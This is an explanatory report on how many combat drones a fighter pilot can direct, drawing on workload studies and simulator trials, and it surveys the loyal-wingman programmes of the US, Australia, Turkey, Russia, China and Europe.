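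Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added such waiting times to the estimate. Drones wait while the operator deals with others, works out what is going on, or fails to notice that they need her. In their simulation, waiting cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67 per cent, and failing to notice caused most of the delay. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the number fell by 36 per cent. Those cuts would reduce the five drones above to between one and two, or to about three with high automation. The percentages come from that simulation, however, and would be different in a fighter cockpit.

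Olsen and Goodrich list other limits. Extra robots are useless when there are only two targets, or when the robots get in one another's way. Each interaction also takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing and what it can do. A long neglect time can be a bad sign, because engineers can lengthen it simply by slowing the robot down. For example, a drone that circles for ten minutes needs very little supervision but also contributes very little.

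People in robot experiments, who did not also have to fly a fighter, have directed more machines than a fighter pilot is likely to manage. In early trials with simulated robots, performance levelled off at about eight robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve. *GURU* (2026) describes DARPA field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types, though that person's workload repeatedly exceeded the researchers' threshold for overload.

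### Pilots in simulators

The most useful public data come from the Bundeswehr University in Munich, where eight German Air Force pilots flew a simulated fighter with combat drones. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) compared two ways of giving orders to a team such as one fighter and three drones. In the manual version, the pilot assigned each task to a drone and arranged the timing. In the other, planning software fitted each task into the schedule and adjusted the tasks that depended on it.

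Among orders that took 20 seconds or less, the planning software saved an average of only 0.9 seconds per order. It helped much more when one task depended on another, such as scouting a target before attacking it. The pilots made three errors when planning by hand and two with the software. Finding and correcting an error took about 180 seconds by hand and about 20 with the software, which pointed out the conflict. Five errors are too few for a firm comparison, but an enemy jet flying at 300 metres a second covers 54 kilometres in 180 seconds.

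*MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"*, from Universität der Bundeswehr München, describes full missions in which pilots directed up to three combat drones and one swarm of smaller ones. The pilots completed every main mission, and none reported feeling overwhelmed. Their average workload scores on a standard 0-to-100 questionnaire ranged from about 30 in the easiest missions to 49 in the hardest. But pilots twice flew closer to enemy interceptors than their rules allowed, and one strayed from the aircraft he was supposed to protect.

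These results probably overstate how well the concept would work. The researchers automated much of the radar work and made the jet easy to fly, because they expected future fighters to be like that. They compare the pilot's job in most situations to that of an operator in a ground control station. A pilot in a real jet also has to cope with hard turns, heat, vibration and fatigue, as *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* points out. Automation may reduce her routine work but still leave her responsible for rare emergencies that need an immediate response.

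Even on the ground, an operator who divides attention among several drones misses more. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, experienced military drone operators watched for vehicles entering and leaving an area. A team of three people with three drones missed 1 per cent of them, and a single operator with three drones and some software aids missed 3 per cent. But the single operator reported the same vehicle twice in only 8 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent for the team, and got the mission running smoothly in 3.5 minutes instead of 13. A single commander has less to coordinate, which is also an argument for giving one pilot several drones.

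Flight tests provide little evidence about workload. Airbus (2018) had a commander control five target drones over the Baltic Sea from a crewed command plane, so the commander did not have to fight. The Navy's simulator trial with F-35 pilots was closer to the real job, but the Navy has released no workload scores.

### Two, five or eight?

Officials have given very different numbers, starting with Kendall's two to five drones per fighter. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said the ratio had turned out to be "bigger than we thought". He credited fairly simple software that had cut pilots' workload. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* also quotes Jim Taiclet, chief executive of Lockheed Martin, as saying the same day that an F-35 could already control up to eight drones.

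Nobody can check either statement, because the Air Force classifies the number and Lockheed has published no data on how well a pilot performed with eight. Taiclet may have meant that the equipment can send orders to eight drones, which is much easier to achieve. Under the fan-out formula, a pilot who spends 15 seconds on each interaction and 40 per cent of her time on drones can direct eight only if each works alone for 285 seconds, nearly five minutes, between interactions. That is plausible on a patrol but very unlikely in a missile fight.

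Clark, of Lockheed's Skunk Works, was more cautious in 2022, saying that giving pilots direct control of many drones was "not a tenable path", according to TWZ's *Vision For Future Manned-Unmanned Air Combat Laid Out By Skunk Works*. He proposed software that monitors the crewed aircraft's actions and adjusts the drone's behaviour without an order.

The Air Force still regards workload as an unsolved problem. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference that information was already overwhelming operators. He warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the service has connected everything. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that it is unclear how many drones the Air Force now expects one person to manage, and that past suggestions have ranged from three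 to eight. Cropsey's warning does not contradict Kunkel, who was describing what simulations and tests had achieved, but it makes eight drones per pilot look optimistic for the first squadrons.

### Tablets, voice and preset plays

Most tests have used touchscreen tablets. A tablet can show a map and let the pilot point to a specific aircraft, but she has to look down and take a hand off the controls, and precise tapping is difficult in a hard turn. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, add that a 14-inch screen can show only a limited amount of live data at once. They propose a direct connection between the pilot's nervous system and the drone, which air forces are a long way from being able to install.

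Voice commands would leave the pilot's eyes and hands free, and pilots of the European Typhoon fighter can already use them for some routine cockpit functions. Speech works less well when the pilot is straining to breathe under high acceleration or someone else is talking on the radio. It is also a clumsy way to pick out one of four aircraft. A misheard order about a weapon could be disastrous, so the software would have to show the pilot what it had understood and wait for her to confirm. No published trials compare voice with a tablet for directing combat drones, so this is a judgement based on what each method requires of the pilot.

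A preset play is a tactic that the pilot has rehearsed with the software. She picks "screen" or "jam and withdraw" and marks the area, and the software assigns each drone a role. She could choose the play by touch, voice or a button on the control stick. Plays reduce the interaction time per drone because one order covers several. If a pilot spends 40 per cent of her time directing eight drones, each drone must work alone for 285 seconds at a time when she directs them separately, but only 60 seconds when they work as two groups of four.

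The German pilots liked this approach. In complex situations that called for several drones, they gave one order to the team 81 per cent of the time. Those orders produced 105 tasks, and the pilots reassigned only nine. In all nine, the software had given the task to the pilot's own fighter, and the pilot did not want to do it.

When a play fails, it fails for the whole group at once. If the enemy does something the play does not cover, four drones may need new orders in the same few seconds, and the pilot must again handle them one by one. So she also needs a play for getting out of trouble and a way to correct a single drone without cancelling the whole tactic. Heilemann and colleagues found that pilots valued being able to switch between ordering the team and ordering one aircraft.

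### Trusting the drone enough, but not too much

A pilot who distrusts a drone checks it more often than she needs to. If she looks every 15 seconds at a drone that can work alone for 60, she can supervise two drones instead of five, however good the software is. A pilot who trusts a drone too much may leave it alone after it has started to go wrong. A pilot with well-calibrated trust relies on the drone in the situations it handles well and watches it closely in the others.

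Too much trust in automation has already killed people. Hayhurst and colleagues cite friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air-defence system, whose operators were supposed to approve its decisions but relied on it so heavily that it became an autonomous weapon in practice. A pilot with 15 seconds to approve a drone's attack could develop the same habit, and her approval would then satisfy the Air Force's rule about human decisions without adding any judgement.

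The German missions showed a milder problem. In one, the drones could find and attack air-defence sites within an area the pilot had marked. Pilots rated its workload at about 42, compared with about 49 for a similar mission with a decoy swarm, but afterwards three-quarters of them could not say how many sites there had been or of what type. The automation saved them effort partly by leaving them less aware of what was happening, which is a serious drawback when their main job is supposed to be situational awareness.

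In MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*, Colonel Helfrich says pilots in early CCA work wanted to see every piece of information and control every detail. As they grew comfortable, they told the engineers that they did not need to see it all. They may have learned which details mattered, or they may have become complacent. Testers could find out by making a drone fail without warning and seeing whether the pilots notice.

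One study compared reliable and unreliable drones to see whether one bad drone would make pilots distrust the whole group, which researchers call the pull-down effect. Experienced fighter pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, so a single failure need not make pilots distrust the other drones.

DARPA has tried to measure trust by watching what pilots do. In 2021 it described flights in a two-seat L-29 jet at the University of Iowa, part of the programme that later put dogfighting software on the X-62A. The pilot in the back seat worked on a battle-management task while a safety pilot in the front manoeuvred the jet as the software directed. Sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's physical responses, and researchers compared the time that pilot spent on the task with the time spent looking outside to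 check on the software. Behaviour is a better measure than a questionnaire, but DARPA's announcement included no scores, and looking outside less often could indicate either justified trust or too much of it.

Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute set out five conditions for teaming in 2022. Losey (2022), in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*, summarises them:

- The pilot's tasks must not overwhelm her.
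- Pilots must help develop the drones from early on and learn how they will behave.
- Pilots must be able to depend on the drones' autonomy.
- They must keep control even when the battle changes quickly.
- The work must go to whichever partner, human or machine, does it better.

Penney also argued that the drones' value would depend more on good teamwork than on their weapons or sensors. The Air Force has since involved pilots early in the programme and set up a special unit to fly the drones. But it ordered the first aircraft into production in June 2026, and Cropsey's warning six months later concerned the first condition on Penney's list.

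In a large attack, every pilot nearby, not just the leader, has to trust that the drones will stay in their assigned block of sky, according to Air Force officials in Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*.

### Who should give the orders?

*Cockpit or Command Center?*, a CSIS study, compares directing drones from a fighter and from a command centre. A pilot near the fight can react faster to a surprise, while staff in a command centre can see more of the war and combine drones with ships, missiles and other aircraft. The analysts worked through a fictional campaign against an equal opponent and reached a different answer for each type of mission.

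| Mission | Who should direct the drones | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting enemy fighters or attacking air defences | Fighter pilot | The situation changes quickly |
| Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | Air-defence commander in a radar aircraft or on the ground | Ships and missile batteries share the job |
| Attacking supply routes | Command centre | Planners choose and time the targets in advance |
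| Searching an area for moving ground targets | Fighter pilot | Nobody knows beforehand where the targets are |
| Supporting troops in close contact | Controller on the ground with them | That person knows where the friendly troops are |

The analysts favor the fighter pilot in two of the five missions. This is informed judgement, since they ran no trials and measured no workload. They also imagined one fighter leading as many as ten drones, a number that no public evidence supports. They recommend trying different arrangements in war games and at Red Flag.

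The case for having a fighter pilot direct the drones is strongest in the air battle close to the enemy. Kunkel said that a drone is less likely to be cut off if a person is in an aircraft next to it. That is equally true of an F-22, but the F-35 stands out for the number that allied air forces will own.

A radar aircraft such as the E-3 has enough controllers to assign some to drones, and they don't have to fly the aircraft at the same time. If each controller had five drones, as in the calm example, four controllers could supervise 20. An aircraft at 9,000 metres also has line of sight to a drone at 10,000 metres from about 800 kilometres away. But in a war with China it would have to stay far behind the fighters, and a jammer near the drones would have the advantage over its more distant transmitter. If the controllers gave the orders, F-35 pilots would still supply much of the information.

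A ground station is the safest place for the director, but it provides the worst link to the drones. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that the long-distance links used for Reapers are poorly suited to air combat. They may work much better for an attack on a fixed target, because planners can settle most of the orders before take-off. In that case, the drones could operate without an F-35.

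The Air Force seems to be preparing to direct drones from a mix of platforms. Slides from AFLCMC, the Air Force centre that buys its aircraft, describe CCAs as "battle managed" in teams instead of flown, with several kinds of platform able to give them tactical orders. Air Data News' *US Air Force tests how small teams will operate* reports that staff in one exercise gave tasks to a YFQ-44A from several places instead of one control centre. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want to pass control of drones to one another in flight.

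Sharing control also creates problems. The CSIS analysts imagine F-35s and drones hunting for enemy fighters when a command post learns that other enemy jets are about to attack a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command post could send the drones to protect it and leave the F-35s to continue at greater risk. That may be the right decision for the whole force, but the F-35 pilots planned their fight around those drones. Whoever takes over also needs time to learn what the drones are doing, and each drone's software needs a clear rule about whose orders to follow if two commanders disagree or a link fails. Under shared control, the F-35 pilot commands the drones for part of the mission, most usefully when jamming has cut off everyone else.

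### A second person in the cockpit

A two-seat version of China's stealthy J-20 fighter could avoid some of the workload problem. Photographs of it appeared in 2021, and it flew over the military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Chinese state media have suggested that the person in the back seat could direct drones. China has published nothing about how many drones a crew can handle, so the jet's existence doesn't show how well the idea works.

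Western air forces have long divided the work this way. In a two-seat F/A-18F, the person in front usually flies, navigates and talks on the radio, while the one behind operates weapons, sensors or jamming equipment, according to *Always in (partner) action*. Under the fan-out estimate, a back-seat officer who only directs drones could supervise five in calm conditions and two in combat. A lone pilot with 40 per cent of her time to spare could supervise two in calm conditions and none in combat. In the 2024 test, the person who directed two L-29s by touchscreen also sat in the back seat and was not flying the aircraft.

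Two people have to coordinate, though. The pilot may turn away when the officer behind her needs the jet's antenna to point at a drone, and they need a shared understanding of the plan. *Always in (partner) action* concludes that working as a pair may improve performance in simulated flight only when the partners are in a suitable mental state for the task. A second seat also takes space from fuel or equipment, puts another life at risk and requires another trained person, which is a drawback for an air force already short of pilots. With the same two people, the Air Force could instead fly two single-seat F-35s. They would carry more missiles and sensors, but they would cost more and leave no one free to concentrate on the drones.

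The F-35 has no two-seat version, and adding one would mean redesigning a stealthy airframe. Better software may make a second crew member unnecessary, as the Air Force is counting on with its single-seat F-22s. If it does not, the Air Force could use the F-15E, which already has a back-seat officer and is among the types it is considering for CCA control. The F-15E lacks stealth, so it would have to stay farther from the enemy, but an F-35 could fly ahead and find the targets while the officer in the F-15E directed the drones.

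## Which programmes have built and flown these teams?

The United States has the largest public orders for loyal wingmen, but Australia and Turkey were ahead of it in using a jet drone to destroy a flying target with a long-range missile. Russia sent a drone of this kind into combat and lost it. The table gives each programme's main public milestone and its date.

| Programme | Country | Drone | Intended crewed leader | Main public milestone |
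|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA Increment 1 | United States | General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance, Anduril FQ-44A Fury | F-22 first | In production; an F-22 pilot directed a prototype in October 2026 |
| CCA Increment 2 | United States | Not chosen | Not announced | Nine companies refined concepts in 2026 |
| Marine Corps CCA | United States | Kratos MQ-58 Valkyrie | F-35 | Chosen in January 2026 |
| Navy CCA | United States | Not chosen | Carrier-based fighters | Design studies from 2025 |
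| Ghost Bat | Australia | Boeing MQ-28 | F/A-18F, with an E-7A radar aircraft | Destroyed a target drone in December 2025 |
| Kızılelma | Turkey | Baykar Kızılelma | F-16, later the Kaan | Destroyed a jet target drone in November 2025 |
| Okhotnik | Russia | Sukhoi S-70 | Su-57 | Lost over Ukraine in October 2024 |
| Sharp Sword | China | GJ-11 | Probably the J-20 | Shown flying with a J-20 in November 2025 |
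| Feihong | China | FH-97A | Probably the J-20 | Full-size model in 2022 |
| Mosquito | Britain | Spirit AeroSystems design | Typhoon, F-35 | Cancelled in June 2022 before it flew |
| Wingman | Germany | Airbus Wingman | Typhoon | Full-size model in June 2024, then paused |

### The Valkyrie and the Marine Corps

Kratos's XQ-58 Valkyrie has been flying longer than any other American drone built as a loyal wingman. The Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned it in 2016 to find out how cheaply a company could build a jet drone with useful range, and it first flew in Arizona in March 2019. A rocket launches it from a rail and it lands under a parachute, so it needs no runway. The laboratory used it to test radio gateways and AI pilots, but the Air Force never bought a fleet.

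The Marine Corps bought two for trials and flew the first in October 2023. In January 2026 it chose Northrop Grumman and Kratos to develop an operational version, with Northrop supplying the mission equipment and software. TWZ reports that the first ones should arrive in 2029.

The Marines have the strongest reason of any American service to use the F-35 as the leader. They are replacing all their older fighters with F-35s, so a Marine drone will soon have no other fighter to accompany. They also plan to fight from small, scattered bases, so a drone that needs no runway suits them better than one that needs a long runway.

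### The first CCAs

In April 2024 the Air Force picked General Atomics and Anduril from five bidders to build prototypes, leaving out Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. General Atomics had a head start because it had first flown a sensor-carrying drone, the XQ-67A, two months earlier. Anduril's Fury began as a practice opponent for fighter pilots, designed by a small company that Anduril bought in 2023.

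In March 2025, the U.S. Air Force designated the prototypes YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, where Y stands for prototype, F for fighter and Q for uncrewed aircraft. The service announced the YFQ-42A's first flight that August, less than two years after the programme began (*Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*). The YFQ-44A followed at the end of October.

Anduril's YFQ-44A began weapons testing in February 2026 by flying with inert weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. Engineers first checked how the aircraft handled with the weapons attached. They then tested the data connection between the aircraft and the weapon, and confirmed in simulation that the drone carried out an operator's commands exactly. The U.S. Air Force described these steps in July, when it announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert.

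In April a General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after take-off, and the type did not fly again for about six weeks, until the company had a software fix. Colonel Helfrich told reporters that the crash had not affected the decision to buy from both companies. Having two types limited the disruption, because a fault in one company's flight software need not ground the other's aircraft.

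On 17 June the Air Force ordered both into production, four months ahead of schedule. It had invited all five original bidders to compete again, and the same two won. The contracts cover the first three lots, and Helfrich did not say how the Air Force would divide them. The split will depend partly on how quickly each company can deliver. The Aviationist (2026) reported that by 28 July General Atomics was manufacturing the FQ-42A and Anduril had rolled out the first FQ-44A from its new factory in Ohio. In September the Air Force renamed the General Atomics drone from Dark Merlin to Vengeance and kept the name Fury for Anduril's.

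The YFQ-42A fired its first missile later in the year, also over the Mojave. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that it was the first CCA to launch one from an internal weapons bay. The Fury carries its missiles under its wings, which keeps the airframe small and simple but makes the drone easier to detect on radar when armed. The Air Force is buying both designs, and its pilots may come to prefer one for scouting and the other for shooting.

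The programme has moved quickly by Pentagon standards, with only twenty-six months between the prototype contracts and the production order. The next few years will be harder, because going from 150 drones at the end of the decade to 500 in 2032 would require the two companies to deliver roughly 120 to 175 a year. The upper end of that range is nearly as many as the number of F-35s Lockheed Martin produces each year.

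### An F-22 pilot directs a Fury

In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in flight, the first time a pilot in another aircraft had controlled a CCA. According to the Air Force announcement that D'Urso quotes, the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback" and issued "high-level tactical directives". The drone's software turned these into what the Air Force called dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The flight took place over Nevada, according to Lenta.ru's *F-22 впервые поуправлял FQ-44* (2026), which cites TWZ.

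The Air Force started with a stand-in drone, the MQ-20 Avenger. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an Avenger over the Nevada Test and Training Range. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) called it a first for the CCA effort. General Atomics, which makes the Avenger, worked on the demonstration with Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-22, and the electronics company L3Harris. In February 2026, another F-22 pilot directed an Avenger over California.

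Meanwhile, Anduril tested the connection to its own drone on the ground. It first ran the control software against a simulated aircraft (software-in-the-loop testing), then connected real computers to the simulation (hardware-in-the-loop testing), and finally tested on the aircraft itself. In the summer, crewed fighters flew beside both types of CCA without controlling them. The control flight came a few weeks after these formation flights became public.

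The October flight was a modest technical step, because F-22 pilots had already given similar orders to an Avenger. This time, though, the drone was one the Air Force is buying. The pilot had only one drone and no real enemy, so it would take a harder test to support the claim by General Wilsbach, the chief of staff, that the flight showed "the power of crewed-uncrewed teaming".

The word "quarterback" can also mislead. Lieutenant General Masiello used it to describe the F-35 helping other crewed aircraft in combat, whereas the F-22 pilot in Nevada was giving orders to a drone.

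### Why the F-22 is the threshold platform

Kendall's original calculation paired the drones with the F-47 and the F-35 and left out the F-22. The Air Force probably put the F-22 first for practical reasons.

Boeing won the contract for the F-47, a new fighter, in March 2025, and the Air Force planned a first flight in 2028. Squadrons will receive it well after the first drones, so the drones need an existing aircraft to lead them.

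The F-22 is also better suited than the F-35 to the drones' first job, air combat, as Air Force planners had already assumed in 2009. An F-22 squadron preparing to fight other aircraft could immediately use extra missiles and a sensor flying ahead of it.

Modifying the F-22 may be simpler too. The jet has an added computer module, the Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment (GRACE), meant to make it easier to install new software, including programs for controlling drones. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that the pilot's tablet worked through this module in the Avenger flight. The Air Force's 2026 budget proposal requested F-22 kits that included "tablets, cables, and associated materials", TWZ reported.

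Only the U.S. Air Force flies the F-22, so it can change the jet without consulting anyone else. An F-35 software change has to go through a programme that is shared by three American services and more than a dozen other countries and already has a long queue of late upgrades.

That last reason is weaker than it looks, because a tablet could spare the F-35 most of the wait too. In the General Atomics test in May 2026, the F-35 controlled an Avenger over a data link through low-orbit satellites, according to MOAA. The link needed neither the F-35's narrow-beam radio nor a radio line of sight between the two aircraft. So the F-35 could probably have gone first if the Air Force had made it the priority. The choice of the F-22 reflects the mission and fleet the service wanted to start with more than any fixed limit of the F-35.

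The F-22 cannot lead the drones alone for long. The fleet is small, production ended in 2011, and the Air Force uses some of the aircraft for training. One of the other types it is considering, such as the F-35A, will probably have to lead drones too.

### Off to Florida

On 3 December 2026 the Air Force confirmed that CCAs had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for their first large exercise, Emerald Flag. Trevithick and Altman used flight-tracking data to follow two of each type to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida (*USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, 2026).

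The exercise should be a harder test than a two-aircraft demonstration. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Air Force's experimental CCA unit, said in September that the drones would join fourth- and fifth-generation fighters in an offensive mission against an opposing air force. He expected it to be the first live "end-to-end" trial of a CCA's part in such a mission. He said it would be small and would show whether pilots trust the drones, as well as whether the radio and "the button I push to say 'target'" work.

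Moving the drones there was itself a test, because American aviation rules restrict where uncrewed aircraft can fly. The Air Force needed special clearances, and crewed chase planes almost certainly escorted the drones. These restrictions matter for the claim that CCAs can operate from almost anywhere. In wartime a commander could ignore some of them, but units that seldom move their drones in peacetime will have little practice at doing so.

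The trip also gives a rough check on range, because neither type can refuel in flight. Creech is about 2,870 kilometres from Tyndall. If the drones flew non-stop, they could have flown about 1,400 kilometres out and returned, or less if they used fuel in a fight. That is fairly close to the published estimate for the General Atomics drone.

In an earlier exercise at a base in California, the experimental unit's airmen flew a YFQ-44A with the base's test wing to refine procedures for deploying the drones and keeping them supplied near an enemy, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

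### The second batch and the Navy

The Air Force has not chosen a drone for its second batch, Increment 2. Nine companies refined concepts in fiscal 2026, but more than 20 can compete in the next design phase, including companies that missed the early work or lost the first competition, according to Aviation Today.

Northrop Grumman, one of the losing companies, built a new drone without waiting for an order. It revealed the aircraft, now called Talon Blue, in December 2025, and the Air Force designated it the YFQ-48A prototype later that month. Northrop said Talon Blue had half as many parts as its losing design, was about 450 kilograms lighter and was quicker to build. Talon Blue is a different aircraft from Northrop's Talon IQ. The designation shows that the Air Force is interested in the drone, but doesn't mean it will buy any.

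The U.S. Navy is further behind. In 2025 it was paying Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman for design studies of a carrier drone, while Lockheed Martin worked on the control system. A carrier drone has to survive catapult launches and hard landings, and a crew has to move it around a crowded deck, so the Navy cannot simply copy the Air Force's aircraft. TWZ reports that the Navy does not intend to delay its CCAs for its next crewed fighter, the F/A-XX.

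The Navy has flown crewed and uncrewed aircraft together. In 2021 a Boeing prototype of its MQ-25 tanker drone refuelled an F/A-18F, an E-2D radar aircraft and an F-35C in flight. The drone followed a planned route and the crewed aircraft came to it, so the flights gave more experience of flying safely at close quarters than of directing a drone in combat.

### Australia's Ghost Bat

Australia's project was called Loyal Wingman before the US Air Force's CCA programme existed. Boeing unveiled the drone near Melbourne in February 2019 and first flew it two years later at Woomera, a test range in South Australia. The Royal Australian Air Force named it the MQ-28 Ghost Bat in 2022. It is nearly 12 metres long, and Boeing gives its range as more than 3,700 kilometres. Ground crews can swap its nose section to fit different sensors.

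The Ghost Bat's most important partner so far has been the E-7A Wedgetail, an airliner fitted with a large radar. In a test that Boeing announced in June 2025, one operator aboard a Wedgetail controlled two Ghost Bats on a mission against an airborne target. This supports the idea that a crew member who isn't flying the aircraft could direct several drones at once, but a test with two drones can't show how many.

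In the missile test on 8 December 2025, a Ghost Bat, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet took off from separate places. An operator in the E-7A took charge of the Ghost Bat, which joined the Super Hornet in formation. The Super Hornet found and tracked a jet-powered target drone and shared the track with the other two aircraft. The Ghost Bat moved into position, the E-7A crew authorised the attack, and the Ghost Bat destroyed the target with an AIM-120.

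The fighter sensed the target, the crew of the radar aircraft decided to attack, and the drone fired. Neither crewed aircraft was an F-35, although Australia owns 72. The Super Hornet has a second crew member and shares a standard data link with the E-7A, which may have made the test simpler. The same week, the Australian government agreed to spend about A$1.4 billion on the next stage, including six operational Ghost Bats and a prototype of a more advanced version.

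In 2026 the Ghost Bat also flew with an F-15EX in Valiant Shield, a large American exercise in the Pacific. Trevithick and Altman report that the Air Force's experimental CCA unit was involved, although the Ghost Bat is not part of the American programme.

### Turkey's Kızılelma and the missile tests

Baykar, the Turkish maker of the propeller-driven TB2 drone, first flew its Kızılelma jet drone in December 2022. The Kızılelma has its own fighter-type radar and is designed to use short runways, including the deck of Turkey's assault ship *Anadolu*. In late November 2025, a Kızılelma flying with Turkish F-16s off the Black Sea coast used that radar to track a jet-powered target and hit it with a Turkish Gökdoğan missile. A month later, Baykar flew two Kızılelmas autonomously in close formation.

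The Turkish and Australian shots happened within about ten days of each other. Baykar said its Kızılelma was the first uncrewed aircraft to hit a jet target beyond visual range, and Boeing said its Ghost Bat was the first autonomous aircraft to engage a target with an AIM-120. The Kızılelma found its own target, so it depends less on a crewed partner. The Ghost Bat hit a target that another aircraft had found, which is closer to what a loyal wingman has to do.

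The American tests included neither. In July and late 2026, the two CCAs fired real missiles at simulated targets. Such a shot tests whether the missile separates cleanly and receives the right data, and whether the drone carries out the firing steps correctly. However, the missile's radar has no real target to find at the end of its flight.

The lack of a hit is a fairly small gap in the evidence, because air forces have fired the AIM-120 since the early 1990s and know how well it homes. The larger gap is on the drone's side, because finding a moving aircraft, tracking it and passing good data to the missile are harder than releasing the weapon. The Turkish and Australian tests were also easier than combat, because the target was a drone that everyone knew was coming.

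### Europe changes its plans

Britain cancelled its project before the drone flew. Under Project Mosquito, the Royal Air Force gave Spirit AeroSystems in Belfast a £30 million contract in January 2021 to build a fast jet drone that could accompany the Typhoon and F-35. It planned to fly the prototype by the end of 2023, but ended the project in June 2022, saying that smaller, cheaper drones would be more useful. In 2025 it announced StormShroud instead, a small propeller drone with a jammer. StormShroud supports crewed fighters by jamming, but it is too slow to fly alongside them as a loyal wingman.

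Airbus showed a full-size model of a stealthy drone called Wingman in Berlin in June 2024. It then paused that design and turned to Kratos for a drone that was already flying. By late 2026 the two companies had flown their version, the U740 Valkyrie, in Europe for the first time. Airbus supplies the mission system and hopes to sell the aircraft to the German air force, which wants such drones by 2029. Rheinmetall and Anduril are competing for the same customer with a European Fury, as is the software company Helsing with its own jet drone, the CA-1 Europa, unveiled in September 2025.

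In 2024 France announced that Dassault would develop a stealthy combat drone to accompany the next major version of the Rafale fighter in the 2030s. Dassault can draw on nEUROn, a European demonstrator that first flew in 2012. A separate French, German and Spanish project, the Future Combat Air System, would pair a new fighter with drones called "remote carriers", but Dassault and Airbus have argued for years over who leads work on the fighter.

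In October 2025 the Dutch government signed a letter of intent to take part in the U.S. CCA programme instead of designing its own drone. The Dutch air force has replaced its F-16s with F-35As and flies no other fighter. If it buys the drones, its pilots will have to command them from the F-35 or leave that to someone outside a fighter, so the Dutch have a stronger interest than the U.S. Air Force in having the F-35 equipped for this soon.

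### The S-70 over Ukraine

The Russian S-70 Okhotnik is a stealth-shaped flying wing that weighs about 20 tonnes, far more than the American drones. Sukhoi first flew it in August 2019. The next month it flew for about half an hour with a Su-57, Russia's stealth fighter. The Russian defence ministry said that pairing the two would extend the fighter's radar coverage.

On 5 October 2024 an S-70 drone crossed the front line in eastern Ukraine with a crewed Russian fighter close behind. The fighter shot the drone down with a missile. The wreck fell near Kostiantynivka, in Ukrainian-held territory. Ukrainian forces recovered it and found parts of a glide bomb, so the drone was probably carrying weapons.

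Russia has not explained the loss. The usual interpretation is that the operators lost control of the drone and the fighter pilot destroyed it to stop it reaching Ukraine intact. A fault in the aircraft or Ukrainian jamming could have caused the loss of control. The drone's lost-link routine, if it had one, did not bring it home, and the escorting pilot apparently could not redirect it.

This is one of the few public cases of a heavy combat drone flying with a crewed fighter in a war, and it went badly. It is weak evidence about the American drones, which are much smaller and run different software. A lead pilot can shoot down a drone that has stopped responding to commands but cannot choose where all the pieces land, so designers have to assume that an enemy will eventually examine any secret equipment on board.

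### China's drones on parade

China has shown more designs than any other country but published less about how they perform. A prototype of the GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing strike drone, first flew in 2013, and the type appeared in Beijing's military parade in 2019. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released footage of a GJ-11 flying with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D jamming aircraft. The formation suggests that China wants the three to work together, but the footage does not show who was controlling the drone.

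The FH-97A comes closer to the American idea of a loyal wingman and looks much like the Valkyrie. Its maker, a subsidiary of the state-owned company CASC, displayed a full-size model at the 2022 Zhuhai air show and said the drone could accompany crewed fighters to scout, jam and carry missiles.

At China's parade on 3 September 2025, trucks carried several new jet drones past the crowd. Some were about the size of the American CCAs. At least two were larger and had no tails, and foreign analysts took them for uncrewed fighters that might fly air-combat missions without a crewed leader. Observers could see the drones' shape and approximate size but could learn little about whether they were in service or how their software worked. Still, China has been flying stealthy drones for more than a decade, so it would be unwise to assume that the new ones are only models.

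### Which drones still follow a crewed jet?

The American and Australian programmes began as wingman projects and have remained so. The heavier Russian, Chinese and Turkish drones were designed to fly their own missions. The S-70 and GJ-11 are large strike aircraft, and Baykar presents the Kızılelma as an uncrewed fighter in its own right. Their air forces have since flown them beside crewed jets. There is little sign so far of a wingman project turning into an independent drone.

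Britain has instead moved towards drones that help fighters without flying with them. These cheap drones are easier to buy in quantity, but they cannot carry a long-range missile to a fight between fast jets.

The choice of command aircraft is less settled than the choice of drone. The Americans have used an F-22 and the Australians a radar aircraft, but no announced test has had a pilot direct a CCA from a flying F-35.

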